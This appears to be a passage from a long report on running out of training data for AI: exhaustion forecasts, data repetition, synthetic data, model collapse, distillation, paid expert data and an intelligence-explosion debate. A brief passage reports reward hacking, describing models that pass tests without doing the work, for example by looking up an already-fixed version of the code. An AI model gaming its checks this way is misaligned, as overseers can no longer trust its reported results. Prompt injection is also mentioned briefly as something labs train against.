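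Errors in the estimated stock of text have little effect on the projected exhaustion date because demand grows so fast. Three times as much usable text would delay exhaustion by only about 15 months. Hiring people to write more would not help much either. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that ten million people typing eight hours a day would produce about 70 trillion words in a year and cost hundreds of billions of dollars in wages.

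Epoch AI's 2022 version of the forecast estimated the stock of high-quality text separately, since developers mostly used that kind. In April 2024 its director, Jaime Sevilla, told Semafor that the group had become "a bit more optimistic" because broader kinds of data might also be useful. The forecast has already changed once because Epoch AI revised its view of which text counts.

### The forecast in late 2026

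The forecast window has now opened. If training runs grow fivefold a year from Grok 4's 5 × 10^26 FLOP, they will reach 5 × 10^28 in mid-2028, in the middle of that window. This only weakly confirms the forecast, because both calculations extend similar trends, but the forecast is more than two years old and compute growth has not yet contradicted it.

Text use is harder to check because most frontier labs don't disclose the size of their training sets. A training run on Epoch AI's trend in mid-2026 would have needed about 90 trillion tokens under the rule of 20, or about 200 trillion with fivefold overtraining. The second figure is above the low end of Epoch AI's range for the stock of human-written text. Some labs may therefore already be close to the limit, although reinforcement learning has probably taken a growing share of compute, which would reduce both figures.

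Running out of new text would not necessarily stop progress. Stanford's AI100 project, a long-running study of AI, concluded in November 2026 that scaling is hitting limits, according to Constantin's *Stanford AI100 report* (2026). But Epoch AI's index of model capabilities has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. Returns to pre-training on more text may well be shrinking, but labs have so far found other ways to improve their models, including the synthetic data and reinforcement learning environments that the next section covers.

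### Training on the same text more than once

When fresh text runs short, a lab can train on the same text again. Muennighoff and colleagues (2023) found in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* that this works better than earlier advice had suggested. Up to about four passes, or epochs, were nearly as good as training on the same amount of fresh text, and each further pass added less. Adding computer code to the training data let them scale by a further factor of two.

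Their formula assumed that repetition could become useless but never harmful. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, trained hundreds of models and found that it does become harmful, because a model that sees the same text too often starts to memorise it and gets worse at predicting anything else. They added a penalty to the Chinchilla formula. In its simplest form, with U for the number of different tokens and R for the number of extra passes, it is

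penalty = P × R × N / U

where P is a constant that the researchers estimate. The penalty grows with each extra pass, and it grows faster for large models and small collections of text. Suppose a lab has 500 million tokens and a budget of 2 × 10^19 FLOP. Muennighoff's formula recommends a model with 950 million parameters and seven passes, while Lovelace's recommends 2.2 billion parameters and three passes. Lovelace and colleagues trained both, and the larger model with fewer passes predicted new text better.

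*What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (Chai and Xiong, 2026) compared models that had read their text several times with models of the same size that had read fresh text once. A token in the second pass was worth between 0.87 and 1.02 fresh tokens. Repeated tokens fell to half the value of fresh ones, on average, after about four to five passes at ordinary training budgets, and after about ten when each parameter had many more tokens. When the amount of text stayed the same, the best number of passes fell as models grew, from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion.

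They also found that a fixed collection of text limits how large a model is worth training. With 500 million unique tokens, the lowest predicted loss came at 164 million parameters and about five passes. Using more compute for a larger model or more passes made the model worse, so data was the binding constraint. Lovelace and colleagues go further and write that "Data, not compute, is the bottleneck" across modern training. Their experiments show that data can be the bottleneck, but not that it already is for frontier labs. The models in both studies had at most a few billion parameters, and a frontier model may have a thousand times as many.

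Repetition also adds less to Epoch AI's forecast than it appears to, because the estimate of 300 trillion tokens already assumes that labs repeat their text. The stock would grow only if labs learned to repeat text more efficiently, and some evidence suggests they can. *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* (2025) finds, in theory and in experiments with language models, that large datasets can usefully be repeated more times than small ones. Lovelace and colleagues cut the penalty for repetition by about 70 percent with a stronger version of a standard technique that keeps a model's weights small. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) reports that diffusion models, which learn to fill in missing words anywhere in a passage, gain more from repeated text than standard models do. Extra passes use compute, so a lab with plenty of chips can partly make up for a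 shortage of text.

### Better filtering, books, video and private messages

Filtering reduces the amount of text but can make the remainder more useful. Villalobos and colleagues cite a collection of 5 trillion tokens filtered from Common Crawl, a free public archive of web pages. It outperformed collections curated by hand. If good text lowers the best ratio of tokens to parameters, as *Chinchilla Scaling* reports, better filtering also reduces how much text a lab needs. But Villalobos and colleagues expect modest gains from more careful data selection, which in one study they cite helped about as much as having 20 percent more text.

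Some labs seem to be paying for quality. *AI公司，批量抢购旧书* ("AI companies are buying up old books in bulk"), a July 2026 article in the Chinese trade publication 钛媒体, describes single orders of between 1,000 and 1 million books and reports that booksellers' sales rose fivefold within months. At 80,000 words each, a million different books hold about 100 billion tokens, only 0.03 percent of Epoch AI's estimate of the stock. Labs probably want books because the text is carefully edited and often isn't online.

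Images and video are larger reserves. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that the web's images hold the equivalent of about 300 trillion tokens and its videos about 1,350 trillion, but they conclude that this isn't enough to prevent a shortage. Private text is another large reserve. Closed platforms such as Facebook and Instagram hold on the order of a quadrillion tokens, and so do messaging apps such as WhatsApp. Using all of it would delay exhaustion by about a year and a half, but would also seriously breach users' privacy. No single lab could get all of it, because several companies own it. Of all the text discussed here, private text gives its owners the most power over others because they can withhold it, but much of it is of poor quality.

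The supply also differs by language. Stan (2026), in *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips*, reports that Chinese makes up only 1.3 percent of the world's web content and that Beijing plans to build national datasets for AI by 2028. The low share counts against Kai-Fu Lee's description of China as the Saudi Arabia of data, although Chinese labs can also train on English text.

### Websites that withdraw their text

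Estimates of the stock of human-written text assume that developers can use whatever is online, but many website owners now object to this. Their main tool is robots.txt, a file that lists which pages each crawler, or automated visitor, may copy. Crawlers can ignore it, and several AI developers have been accused of doing so. Site owners can also forbid copying in their terms of service.

*Consent in Crisis* (2024) measured how often website owners restrict the use of their text through robots.txt files or terms of service. In less than a year, robots.txt files had put new restrictions on about 5 percent of the tokens in C4, a widely used collection of web text, and in other major collections. Terms of service restricted nearly 45 percent. If demand grows 2.4-fold a year, losing 5 percent of the whole stock of human-written text would make it run out about three weeks sooner, and losing 45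 percent about eight months sooner. Both estimates assume that the rest of the web resembles C4 and that developers obey the restrictions.

The loss of quality may matter more than the loss of volume. The text that owners withdraw comes disproportionately from news sites and forums, so what remains is older and less varied. Owners also often act too late. *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (2025) examined the sites behind CommonPool, a large collection of images and captions taken from Common Crawl. Common Crawl obeys robots.txt, and 353,000 of the sites' robots.txt files now name its crawler. The study suggests that many owners added the rule after Common Crawl had already archived their pages.

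Websites' refusals to let AI companies copy their text probably favour established labs. A company that copied a site in 2021 still has the copy, while a newcomer that respects the site's refusal has to pay for the text or do without it. Text that was once open to everyone could therefore become partly exclusive to the companies that collected it early.

AI may also be reducing the supply of new writing. On Stack Overflow, a forum where programmers answer one another's questions, new questions fell from more than 200,000 a month to fewer than 50,000 in the two years after ChatGPT appeared, according to 爱范儿's *AI正在吃光互联网，可我们快没东西喂它了* (2026) ("AI is eating up the internet, and we're running out of things to feed it"). Programmers now put many of their questions to chatbots, so conversations that would once have added to a public archive instead add to the private usage data that economists worry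 about, held by the companies that run the chatbots.

### Do diminishing returns erode the lead of big spenders?

If loss falls along a power law, each further cut costs more compute than the last, and a lab's lead shrinks as everyone advances. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that this could eventually put near-frontier AI within almost anyone's reach. They call models with small budgets "meek". Their formula for loss, adapted from Chinchilla's, is

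loss = 1.7 + 1070 / C^0.155

If two labs train models with 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, their losses are about 1.84 and 1.80. If both use a hundred times as much compute, the losses fall to about 1.77 and 1.75. One lab still has ten times as much compute as the other, but the gap in loss has halved.

Gundlach and colleagues show that the gap eventually shrinks even if the richer lab keeps increasing its spending. They compare a developer that always spends $1,000 on training with one that starts at $1,000 and increases its compute spending 3.6-fold every year. Both benefit from better chips, which give 1.4 times as much compute per dollar each year, and from better algorithms, which make each unit of compute count for 2.8 times as much. The gap grows for a little over three years and then shrinks. After ten years it is less than half its peak, even though the big spender uses more than 300,000 times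 as much compute. Stopping the growth in spending after five years, for example because text or electricity ran out, makes little difference.

The weak point is the step from loss to usefulness. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by several of the same researchers, shows that models with small budgets eventually catch up on any measure with a ceiling, such as an exam score, but catch up on a measure without one only if that measure grows extremely slowly with compute.

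A model that gets each step of a task wrong 1 percent of the time has an even chance of finishing a task of about 69 steps. Halving the error rate to 0.5 percent, which takes about 90 times as much compute on Chinchilla's formula, raises that length to about 139 steps. Few users would notice the improvement on a single-step exam, where the score would rise from 99 to 99.5 percent. But a customer who wants an AI agent to work alone on long projects would see the possible length of a project double with each halving of the error rate. In chess, the best programs keep improving, but any cheap phone can already beat the world champion, so more compute no longer matters for beating humans.

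Some rewards go only to whoever is best, however small the margin, and government contracts and trading profits may work this way. The model also assumes that better algorithms reach every developer. The rapid spread of reasoning methods after o1 supports this, but a lab that kept its methods or data secret would slow the others down. Gundlach and colleagues doubt that their result holds in competitive settings, or for models that learn from reinforcement learning and synthetic data, because their argument depends on models learning to predict a fixed body of human text. The argument applies to less of what labs do as they move away from that kind of training.

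The evidence so far is mixed. The gap to the best model on a harder version of MMLU has narrowed quickly among models that cost between $0.50 and $1 per million tokens to use. Among models of a fixed size, a rough stand-in for a fixed training budget, it appears to have stayed the same or grown.

Even where the argument holds, a lead can last long enough to matter. At the growth rates Gundlach and colleagues assume, a developer whose budget never rises would need about 1.7 years to match a rival's present model if the rival used ten times as much compute, and about 3.4 years if it used a hundred times as much. Fogelson and colleagues likewise conclude that, on performance measures with a ceiling, export controls would delay a restricted country but not hold it back permanently.

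## Experiments with synthetic data, distillation and expert-made data

Labs increasingly train their models on material other than existing human text. AI models write some of it, and paid experts make some by hand or build simulated workplaces where models can practise. Training on model-written text may harm a model, and experts are few and expensive.

### Model collapse

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, tested what happens when each generation of models learns from text that the previous generation wrote. They further trained OPT-125m, a small language model that Meta had pre-trained, on wikitext2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They then gave the model each 64-token block of the articles and had it write the next 64 tokens, which produced an artificial dataset as large as the original. They trained the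 next generation on that dataset, had it write another, and continued for at least nine generations. They ran the whole sequence five times because chance affects every training run.

The researchers measured perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 34 means the model is as unsure about the next token as if it were choosing from 34 equally likely ones. OPT-125m scored 115 on the articles before the extra training and 34 after it. Models that learned from generated text lost some of that gain, "from 20 to 28 perplexity points". The writing also got much worse. Given a passage about church towers, the ninth-generation model wrote about jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

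Model collapse starts with the loss of rare content. Suppose one sentence in 1,000 mentions an uncommon fact, and each generation of a model trains on 1,000 sentences written by the previous one. The chance that none of them mentions the fact is 37 percent (0.999^1000), and once the fact is lost, later generations can't recover it. Over enough generations every rare item disappears, until the model produces only one thing. Shumailov and colleagues proved this for simple statistical models that fit their data perfectly, so better training methods alone would not prevent it.

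In this experiment, no human text remained after the first generation, and nobody removed bad output. When the researchers put a random 10 percent of the original articles back into every generation, performance fell only slightly. They still expect a first-mover advantage, because companies that copied the web before AI-written text spread have a cleaner record of human writing than a newcomer can now collect.

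### Adding synthetic data instead of replacing real data

Developers rarely throw old data away. Meta trained each generation of Llama on more text than the last, presumably keeping much of the earlier text. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, therefore compared the effects of replacing old data and adding to it. They trained models of 9 million to 125 million parameters on 470 million tokens of simple children's stories, had each model write a new collection of the same size, and used that collection in training the next model from scratch. Loss rose with every generation when the new stories replaced the old ones, but stayed level or fell when the researchers kept the old stories and added the new ones.

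The accumulating models also had more text to learn from, which could have explained the difference. To check this, the researchers trained other models on synthetic stories alone, in amounts that grew just as fast. Those models still got worse, though more slowly.

The same pattern appears in a simple mathematical setting, where each generation fits a straight-line relationship to data that the previous one produced. The table gives error as a multiple of the error that the first generation adds.

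| What generation i learns from | Error it adds | Total after 100 generations |
|---|---|---|
| One batch from the previous model | 1 | 100 |
| i batches, all from the previous model | 1/i | 5.2 |
| The real data and every synthetic batch so far | at most 1/i² | at most 1.6 |

In the last row, each new batch is a smaller share of the whole, so its mistakes matter less, and the total never exceeds about 1.64 however long the process runs.

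This is good evidence that collapse depends on discarding real data, but the "real" children's stories were themselves synthetic, written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Image models in the same study still got slowly worse as data accumulated, and stopped drawing details such as glasses. The results also don't show that synthetic data helps, only that the damage can be limited.

Theorists still disagree about how much synthetic data is safe. *Context Collapse* (2026) cites a proof that improvement can halt when as little as 0.1 percent of the training data is synthetic. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) concludes that collapse is inevitable with synthetic data alone, but that enough real data keeps models stable. In *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026), Marchi, Silvestre and colleagues derive bounds on how much human data is enough and say the exact minimum is still an open question.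 These analyses mainly concern models that learn from whatever earlier models produce, whereas labs can choose what a model writes about and reject the results they don't want.

### Rephrasing web text

In rephrasing, a model rewrites an existing document, so the facts come from the original author. Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, trained more than 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters to see when this helps. When data was plentiful, models trained on one-third rephrased text and two-thirds ordinary web text reached the same loss five to ten times faster than models trained on web text alone. Training only on rephrased text was no faster. Textbooks that a model had written from scratch, prompted only with keywords, did much worse on their own, and mixtures containing them showed patterns that model-collapse theory predicts.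 The benefits of synthetic data were also smaller for larger models, so they may be limited at the frontier.

Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, compared styles of rephrasing at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models and datasets. They generated more than a trillion tokens and trained models with 1.2 billion parameters on various mixtures. Training on the best ordinary web collection gave an average score of 13.77 across 12 tests.

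| Web pages rewritten as | Synthetic text only | Half synthetic, half web |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics problems | 15.20 | 15.31 |
| Tables with a question | 13.74 | 14.83 |
| Lists of questions and answers | 13.12 | 14.45 |
| Tutorials | 12.32 | 14.30 |

Every mixture beat the web collection. Most of the gain came on tests of factual knowledge and reading comprehension, while scores on everyday common sense fell. Some of the gain may come from the rewritten text resembling the tests, since both consist largely of questions and answers.

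A small model can do the rewriting. A generator with 1 billion parameters produced better training data than one with 27 billion. Variety mattered more than neatness. One generator followed its instructions perfectly in a sample of 1,000 outputs, but in a larger sample it began three-quarters of its texts with the same word. Another finished only 68 percent of its solutions and still produced better training data.

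Rephrasing also takes little compute. Niklaus and colleagues produced 486 billion tokens in about 14,700 Nvidia H100 chip-hours. At that rate, 100,000 chips could write 100 trillion tokens, a third of Epoch AI's estimate of the usable stock of human text, in about 30 hours. Replacing half of a high-quality collection with rewritten low-quality pages raised the score from 11.82 to 12.99, so some of the web text that developers now filter out may be useful.

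Synthetic data also gets more out of text that a lab has already used. In *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling*, Yu and Xiong (2026) trained models with 400 million to 2 billion parameters on a tenth of the text that the Chinchilla rule recommends. They also trained a generator to rewrite that text fluently and faithfully, and rewarded it for covering what the model had not yet learned. The rewritten text was worth 3.4 to 5.2 times as many fresh tokens as simple repetition. The two larger models did better than models trained on the full amount of fresh text. If this held at frontier scale, it would postpone the exhaustion of human text by about 17 to 23 months at Epoch AI's projected growth in demand.

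Developers already use the method on a large scale. According to the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), the data company DatologyAI generated more than 8 trillion synthetic tokens for a family of models, the largest of which trained on 17 trillion tokens in total. About 6.5 trillion of these synthetic tokens were rephrased web text. DatologyAI reports that models trained up to 7.7 times faster on BeyondWeb, an earlier dataset of this kind, than on open web data, though the company has a commercial interest in the comparison.

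It is less clear whether a model can do without ordinary web text altogether. *It's All Training* (2026) reports that a model with 600 million parameters trained on SYNTH, a fully synthetic collection the paper introduces, beat the same model trained on web data by a wide margin. In the Hugging Face tests, SYNTH scored 10.03, well below ordinary web text. SYNTH is meant to replace post-training as well as pre-training, so the two teams were probably measuring different skills.

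### Problems with checkable answers

In mathematics and code, a lab can keep synthetic data accurate without human text because a program can check the answers, which is usually easier than finding them. The program can put a proposed solution back into an equation, or run software against a set of tests, and reject whatever fails.

Suppose a model solves a hard problem 5 percent of the time. In 64 attempts, it has a 96 percent chance of getting at least one right. A lab with a checker can train the model on only the correct attempts, which are much better than its average work. Without a checker, the lab cannot tell which three or so of the 64 attempts are right.

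A checker makes collapse much less of a threat because it removes errors at every step and supplies information the model didn't already have. In the collapse experiments, each generation inherited the errors of the last. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) studies this remedy. Reinforcement learning goes further and uses the checker's result as the reward. DeepMind's AlphaZero mastered chess in four hours by playing against itself, which worked because the rules of chess determine who has won.

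No test can settle whether a legal brief, a business plan or a choice of experiment is good. A human expert or another model has to judge it, and the judge may be slow, mistaken or easy to fool. Tests can only partly check code, too. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI labs and their suppliers for Epoch AI, and one researcher told them that many solutions pass the tests although some are much better engineered than others. Models also learn to pass tests without doing the work, which developers call reward hacking. A model asked to fix a bug might look up a later version of the code that already contains the fix. The interviewees considered resistance to reward hacking the most important quality of a training task.

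### Distillation

In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. The Chinese developer DeepSeek distilled its reasoning model, R1, into several versions of Qwen2.5, a model family from the Chinese company Alibaba. Epoch AI compared the distilled models' scores on competition mathematics problems (AIME and MATH) and graduate-level science questions (GPQA).

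| Model | Parameters used per token | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen 32B, distilled | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen 14B, distilled | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen 7B, distilled | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen 1.5B, distilled | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The largest distilled Qwen model scored about nine-tenths as high as R1 on AIME. The smallest scored about a third as high, and on GPQA it did little better than the 25 percent expected from guessing. Small models lose less on easier tests.

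Epoch AI estimates that about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil R1. Chinchilla's pre-training took 350 times as many. This comparison somewhat understates the data that distillation needs, because the 4 billion tokens only added reasoning to Qwen models that Alibaba had already pre-trained. Anthropic has accused MiniMax and two other Chinese developers of distilling its Claude models, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from them.

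How much compute distillation saves depends on the task. It cut the pre-training compute needed by a factor of a hundred or more on MATH, but only several-fold on GPQA. Across a wide range of tasks, Epoch AI tentatively estimates a several-fold saving, and would be surprised if a model a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same broad abilities. Distilled models may also do better on tests than in ordinary use. OpenAI's smaller "mini" models, for example, often do worse on tasks that require recalling a lot of facts. A lab that wants strong reasoning across many kinds of task will probably still need to do its own large-scale reinforcement learning.

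Distillation makes a lab's data harder to keep exclusive. The lab can keep its training data secret, but it sells the model's answers to anyone with an account, and those answers contain some of what the model learned from the data. The lab can limit access to its best models, but it would lose revenue. Distillation mainly helps followers catch up, since nobody can train on a model's outputs until the leader has built it.

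### Paid experts and simulated workplaces

For skills that nobody has written down in enough detail, labs pay people to produce the data. Lawyers, doctors, writers and researchers write worked solutions, grade a model's answers or design tasks for it. Mercor, one of the largest suppliers, sells this work to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, among others. 茄子 (2026), in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* ("The AI 'data factory' behind OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly earned 4.16 billion yuan in the first half, more than in all of last year"), relays figures from The Information that put Mercor's revenue in the first half of 2026 at $614 million, 70 percent more than a year earlier, with 91 percent of it from companies that build foundation models. In November the company raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion. In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*,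 Foody (2026), Mercor's chief executive, announced the investment and wrote that the expertise his company sells is essential to AI, which is "only as useful as the human expertise behind it".

Experts also help to build reinforcement learning environments, which consist of a simulated setting, such as a copy of a spreadsheet program or a travel website, and the actions a model can take in it. A task adds an instruction and an automatic grader. For example, a model might have to build a table of revenue by region from raw sales figures, and the grader would compare it with a correct table. The first environments covered mathematics and coding, and office work is now growing quickly.

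Barber and Denain report typical prices of $200 to $2,000 per task, with rare cases of $20,000. A simple copy of a website costs about $20,000, and a convincing copy of a complex product such as the messaging service Slack can cost around $300,000. A supplier can sell the same environment to several labs, so a lab that wants an advantage from bought data has to pay four to five times as much for exclusive rights.

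A task's difficulty matters as much as its realism. If the model always fails or always succeeds at a task, all its attempts get the same score and it learns nothing from comparing them. Buyers often want at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts, and may drop a task once the model succeeds about 70 percent of the time. Labs therefore keep needing harder tasks as their models improve.

Training on a task can cost more than buying it. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, estimate the compute as follows:

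500,000 tokens per attempt × $15 per million tokens × 64 attempts = $480

A lab that uses the task in five training runs spends $2,400 on compute. Three employees of Mechanize, which sells such tasks, conclude that saving money on the task makes little sense, because a poor task wastes the compute. Their estimate uses the $15 that xAI charged customers for Grok 4's output, so the compute would cost less for a lab that owns its chips. Their point that tasks and compute are complementary inputs doesn't depend on the exact figure.

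Labs still spend far more on compute than on bought data. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. OpenAI's projected spending on research and development compute for 2026 was about $19 billion. The companies differ in size, but *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, an article in the AI newsletter Transformer, describes a similar gap across the industry, with billions of dollars a year going to outside data and tens of billions to compute.

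Zhu and Kang, in *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, reach the opposite ranking, partly by citing the revenue of Scale AI, another data supplier, which earned about $870 million in 2024. That is more than the roughly $480 million that Epoch AI's figures imply OpenAI spent on final training runs that year, but Scale AI's revenue came from many customers. Human data can therefore cost more than the compute for a final run but much less than all the compute a lab uses for research.

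### The case that data slows progress without stopping it

In *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion*, published by the research organisation Forethought in September 2026, its researcher Tom Davidson considers whether a shortage of data could prevent a "software intelligence explosion". In this scenario, AI systems take over AI research and each improvement to their software speeds up the next, while the stock of chips grows slowly. Davidson divides possible shortages into three kinds.

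| Shortage | What the lab lacks | Expected effect on the explosion |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | More data of a kind it already has | Not significant |
| Quality | Better demonstrations of skills already in its data | A slowdown once AI has to surpass the best human examples |
| Coverage | Examples of skills missing from its data | An early slowdown, when AI invents techniques that people have written nothing about |

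Davidson dismisses the quantity of data as a limit because software progress means getting the same ability from less compute and less data. Researchers can also reuse the same data across experiments.

Quality is a more serious problem. Labs now improve their data by filtering web text and paying experts, and both methods rely on skill that people already have. Once AI is better than the experts, it has to create better examples than any that exist, which takes more time and compute. Davidson thinks this is possible because setting a hard problem and checking the answer are easier than solving it.

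The coverage problem, which Davidson calls a "paradigm tax", arises because today's models learned about current AI methods from millions of human-written posts and programs. If an AI system invents a new method, its successors will have no such material to learn from. One paper explaining the method will not be enough, since current models need far more examples than people do. The AI could write a large and varied set of examples itself, but this would slow it down.

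Davidson's central claim is that data problems lengthen every step of progress by about the same proportion. Suppose three successive improvements would take 12, 6 and 3 months without data problems. If each takes 50 percent longer, they take 18, 9 and 4.5 months, so progress still accelerates. Davidson would be surprised if data problems made the whole process take more than twice as long.

The conclusion depends heavily on the penalty staying the same at each step. If it doubled instead, from 2 times to 4 times to 8 times, each of the three improvements would take 24 months and progress would not accelerate. Davidson gives reasons to expect a steady penalty, for example that every new method starts without a library, but no one has yet measured the penalty for AI that does its own research.

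Davidson also argues that AI could learn most other jobs quickly afterwards. If 1,000 people in an occupation recorded their work for four months, the recordings would cover more than 300 years of experience. The larger obstacle is that companies may refuse to share records that give them an advantage over competitors. Davidson expects AI developers to offer them high prices, or to train a separate model for each company that only it can use. Either way, the owner of the records would have bargaining power.

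### Tacit knowledge and scarce experts

Tom Reed, a former researcher at GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, told Transformer that much of the necessary data doesn't exist. AI research requires skills that people learn on the job, including designing experiments, judging which ideas are promising and running very large computing clusters. Much of this knowledge is tacit, meaning the people who have it have never written it down and may be unable to, so even a better learning algorithm couldn't learn it from existing records.

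Reed accepts that people could make the records but doubts that they could do it quickly. Even if every employee at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced AI chips, wore a camera and explained each action, developers would need months of recordings to begin. Their first attempt would fail, and they would then have to learn how to use this new kind of data. Reed expects such delays to add up to several years.

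Some of the disagreement is about scope. Chip manufacturing matters to Reed's example, whereas Davidson's explosion needs no new chips. On research skills, Davidson replies that an AI company can watch its own research directly, see where its models fail and have its researchers build tasks to fix the problem, while a law firm's work is much harder for it to observe. Davidson also concedes that data might significantly delay when AI can take over AI research. Reed's argument is strongest for the period before an explosion begins.

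Peter McIntyre runs Trajectory Labs, which builds environments for several frontier companies, and thinks money alone can't quickly expand the supply of these environments. To teach models to resist prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads, the company needs specialists who can devise such attacks. McIntyre says there are "only so many top red teamers in the world that you can hire", and that rushing the work produces "slop". Recordings of experts at work don't solve this yet because they are too unstructured for current training methods.

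McIntyre benefits if buyers believe that good environments are scarce, but has also seen the problem directly. Another founder told Barber and Denain that finding experts "isn't that hard" and that the hard part is managing them and checking their work. Both could be right about different fields, since the world has many more accountants than experts at attacking AI systems. Either way, the shortage is of skilled people, including managers who can tell good tasks from bad ones.

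### Evidence that would settle the dispute

The most useful evidence would be a measure of how well reinforcement learning generalises. A lab could develop a learning method on mathematics and code, then measure how many examples a model needs to learn something quite different, such as specialised accounting software or an old government computer system. A small and falling number would make Davidson's case much stronger, while Reed's timetable would be more plausible if every kind of work needed its own large set of environments. Davidson acknowledges that generalisation has been fairly limited so far, but argues that a learning method can transfer well even when a trained model's skills don't.

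Researchers could also test the paradigm tax now. They could choose a technique invented after a model's training data ends, give the model only the original paper, and compare how well it uses that technique with how well it uses an older one of similar difficulty. A large gap that persists in newer models would count against Davidson's view that labs can overcome the tax.

A third test is whether progress has slowed in fields where training data already matches the best human work. If it has not, moving beyond human examples may be easier than Davidson fears, and the delay would be shorter than estimated.

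The market for expert data will provide weaker evidence. If McIntyre is right, prices for the hardest tasks should rise sharply while supply barely grows. If models can take over more of the work, experts should receive a smaller share of the revenue. Mercor currently pays about two-thirds of its revenue to contractors and has told investors that its gross margin will rise from 33 percent in the second quarter of 2026 to 46 percent next year and 56 percent in 2030. This forecast is consistent with automation, but Mercor made it while raising money, and it could also widen its margin by charging more.

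### Data as labour and compute

Most of what a lab pays Mercor goes to skilled people, so what the lab may record as spending on data is largely spending on talent. Some of the rest goes to compute. According to TrustList's *Mercor raises $750 million at a $20 billion valuation*, the company spends three times as much on running AI models as on salaries, though the salary figure presumably excludes its contractors. Dina (2026) reported in *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* that Mercor also bought Deeptune, a start-up that builds reinforcement learning environments, in July.

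When a lab generates its own data, the cost is almost entirely compute and its researchers' time. Transformer cites guesses that data generation takes about 20 percent of AI companies' compute, which would come to billions of dollars for each large company. Comparisons of lab spending on data and compute therefore count much of the data as compute. It makes little sense to ask which is scarcer when a lab can turn compute into data, as it can for mathematics problems and rephrased web pages.

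Some data remains a separate resource, because neither money nor chips can reproduce it. Rephrasing still starts from human text, and the experiments mostly favour keeping some human text in the training data. Private records of how a company works are also hard to replace, and their owners can refuse access. Amazon has blocked most AI agents from its website and sued Perplexity, an AI search company, over a tool that shops there for users.

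Labs with the most compute tend to benefit most from data that can be bought or generated. A $1,000 task costs a small lab as much as a large one, but the large lab can use it in more training runs and make more attempts in each.

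## Measurements of who holds compute and what it is spent on

Frontier labs rarely disclose how many chips they use, so outsiders estimate the number from electricity figures, cloud bills and company accounts. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) does this for five large developers. It measures their chips in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same peak computing speed. One H100 can perform up to 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second.

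| Lab | Estimate, end of 2025 | 90% range | Main basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Its own power figures |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google's chips and a guess at DeepMind's share |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | A rival's estimate of its power |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta's chips and a guess at the lab's share |
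| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | Its known data centres |

The figures cover research, training and inference (running a finished model to answer users). SpaceXAI is the former xAI, now part of SpaceX. The ranges for OpenAI and Google DeepMind overlap so much that either could have had the most compute.

### From gigawatts to chips

Of the five, only OpenAI has disclosed its capacity over several years. Its capacity tripled from 0.2 gigawatts (GW) to 0.6 GW during 2024, then tripled again to reach 1.9 GW by the close of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains how to convert the 2025 figure into a number of chips.

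The first step is to settle how much of the power reached computing equipment. Epoch AI thinks there is a 90 percent chance that OpenAI's figure already means this, and a 10 percent chance that it also includes cooling and other loads in the building. It also allows for the figure being slightly wrong, more probably too low than too high. In megawatts (MW), the typical adjustments give

1,900 × 0.99 × 1.04 ≈ 1,950 MW

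Converting megawatts into computing capacity requires knowing which chips are used, because newer chips do more work for the same electricity.

| Nvidia chip | Power per chip, including its share of other equipment | H100-equivalents per chip | H100-equivalents per MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 | 1,453 watts | 1.00 | 688 |
| GB200 | 2,090 watts | 2.53 | 1,210 |

OpenAI mostly rents Nvidia chips on multi-year contracts. Epoch AI therefore assumes that the chips OpenAI added each year matched what Nvidia had been selling about three months earlier. By the end of 2025 that meant roughly three H100-generation chips for every two GB200-generation chips, or about 945 H100-equivalents per megawatt. Multiplying by 1,950 megawatts gives 1.84 million H100-equivalents. The full calculation also includes older, less efficient chips and gives **1.74 million**.

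Most of the doubt is about the power figure. If the 1.9 GW did include cooling, the estimate would fall to just over a million, which Epoch AI considers surprisingly low for a company of OpenAI's size.

Epoch AI checked the result against money. A company's yearly spending on rented chips, divided by the price of renting one for a year, gives the number of chips:

chips = yearly spending ÷ (price per chip-hour × 8,760 hours)

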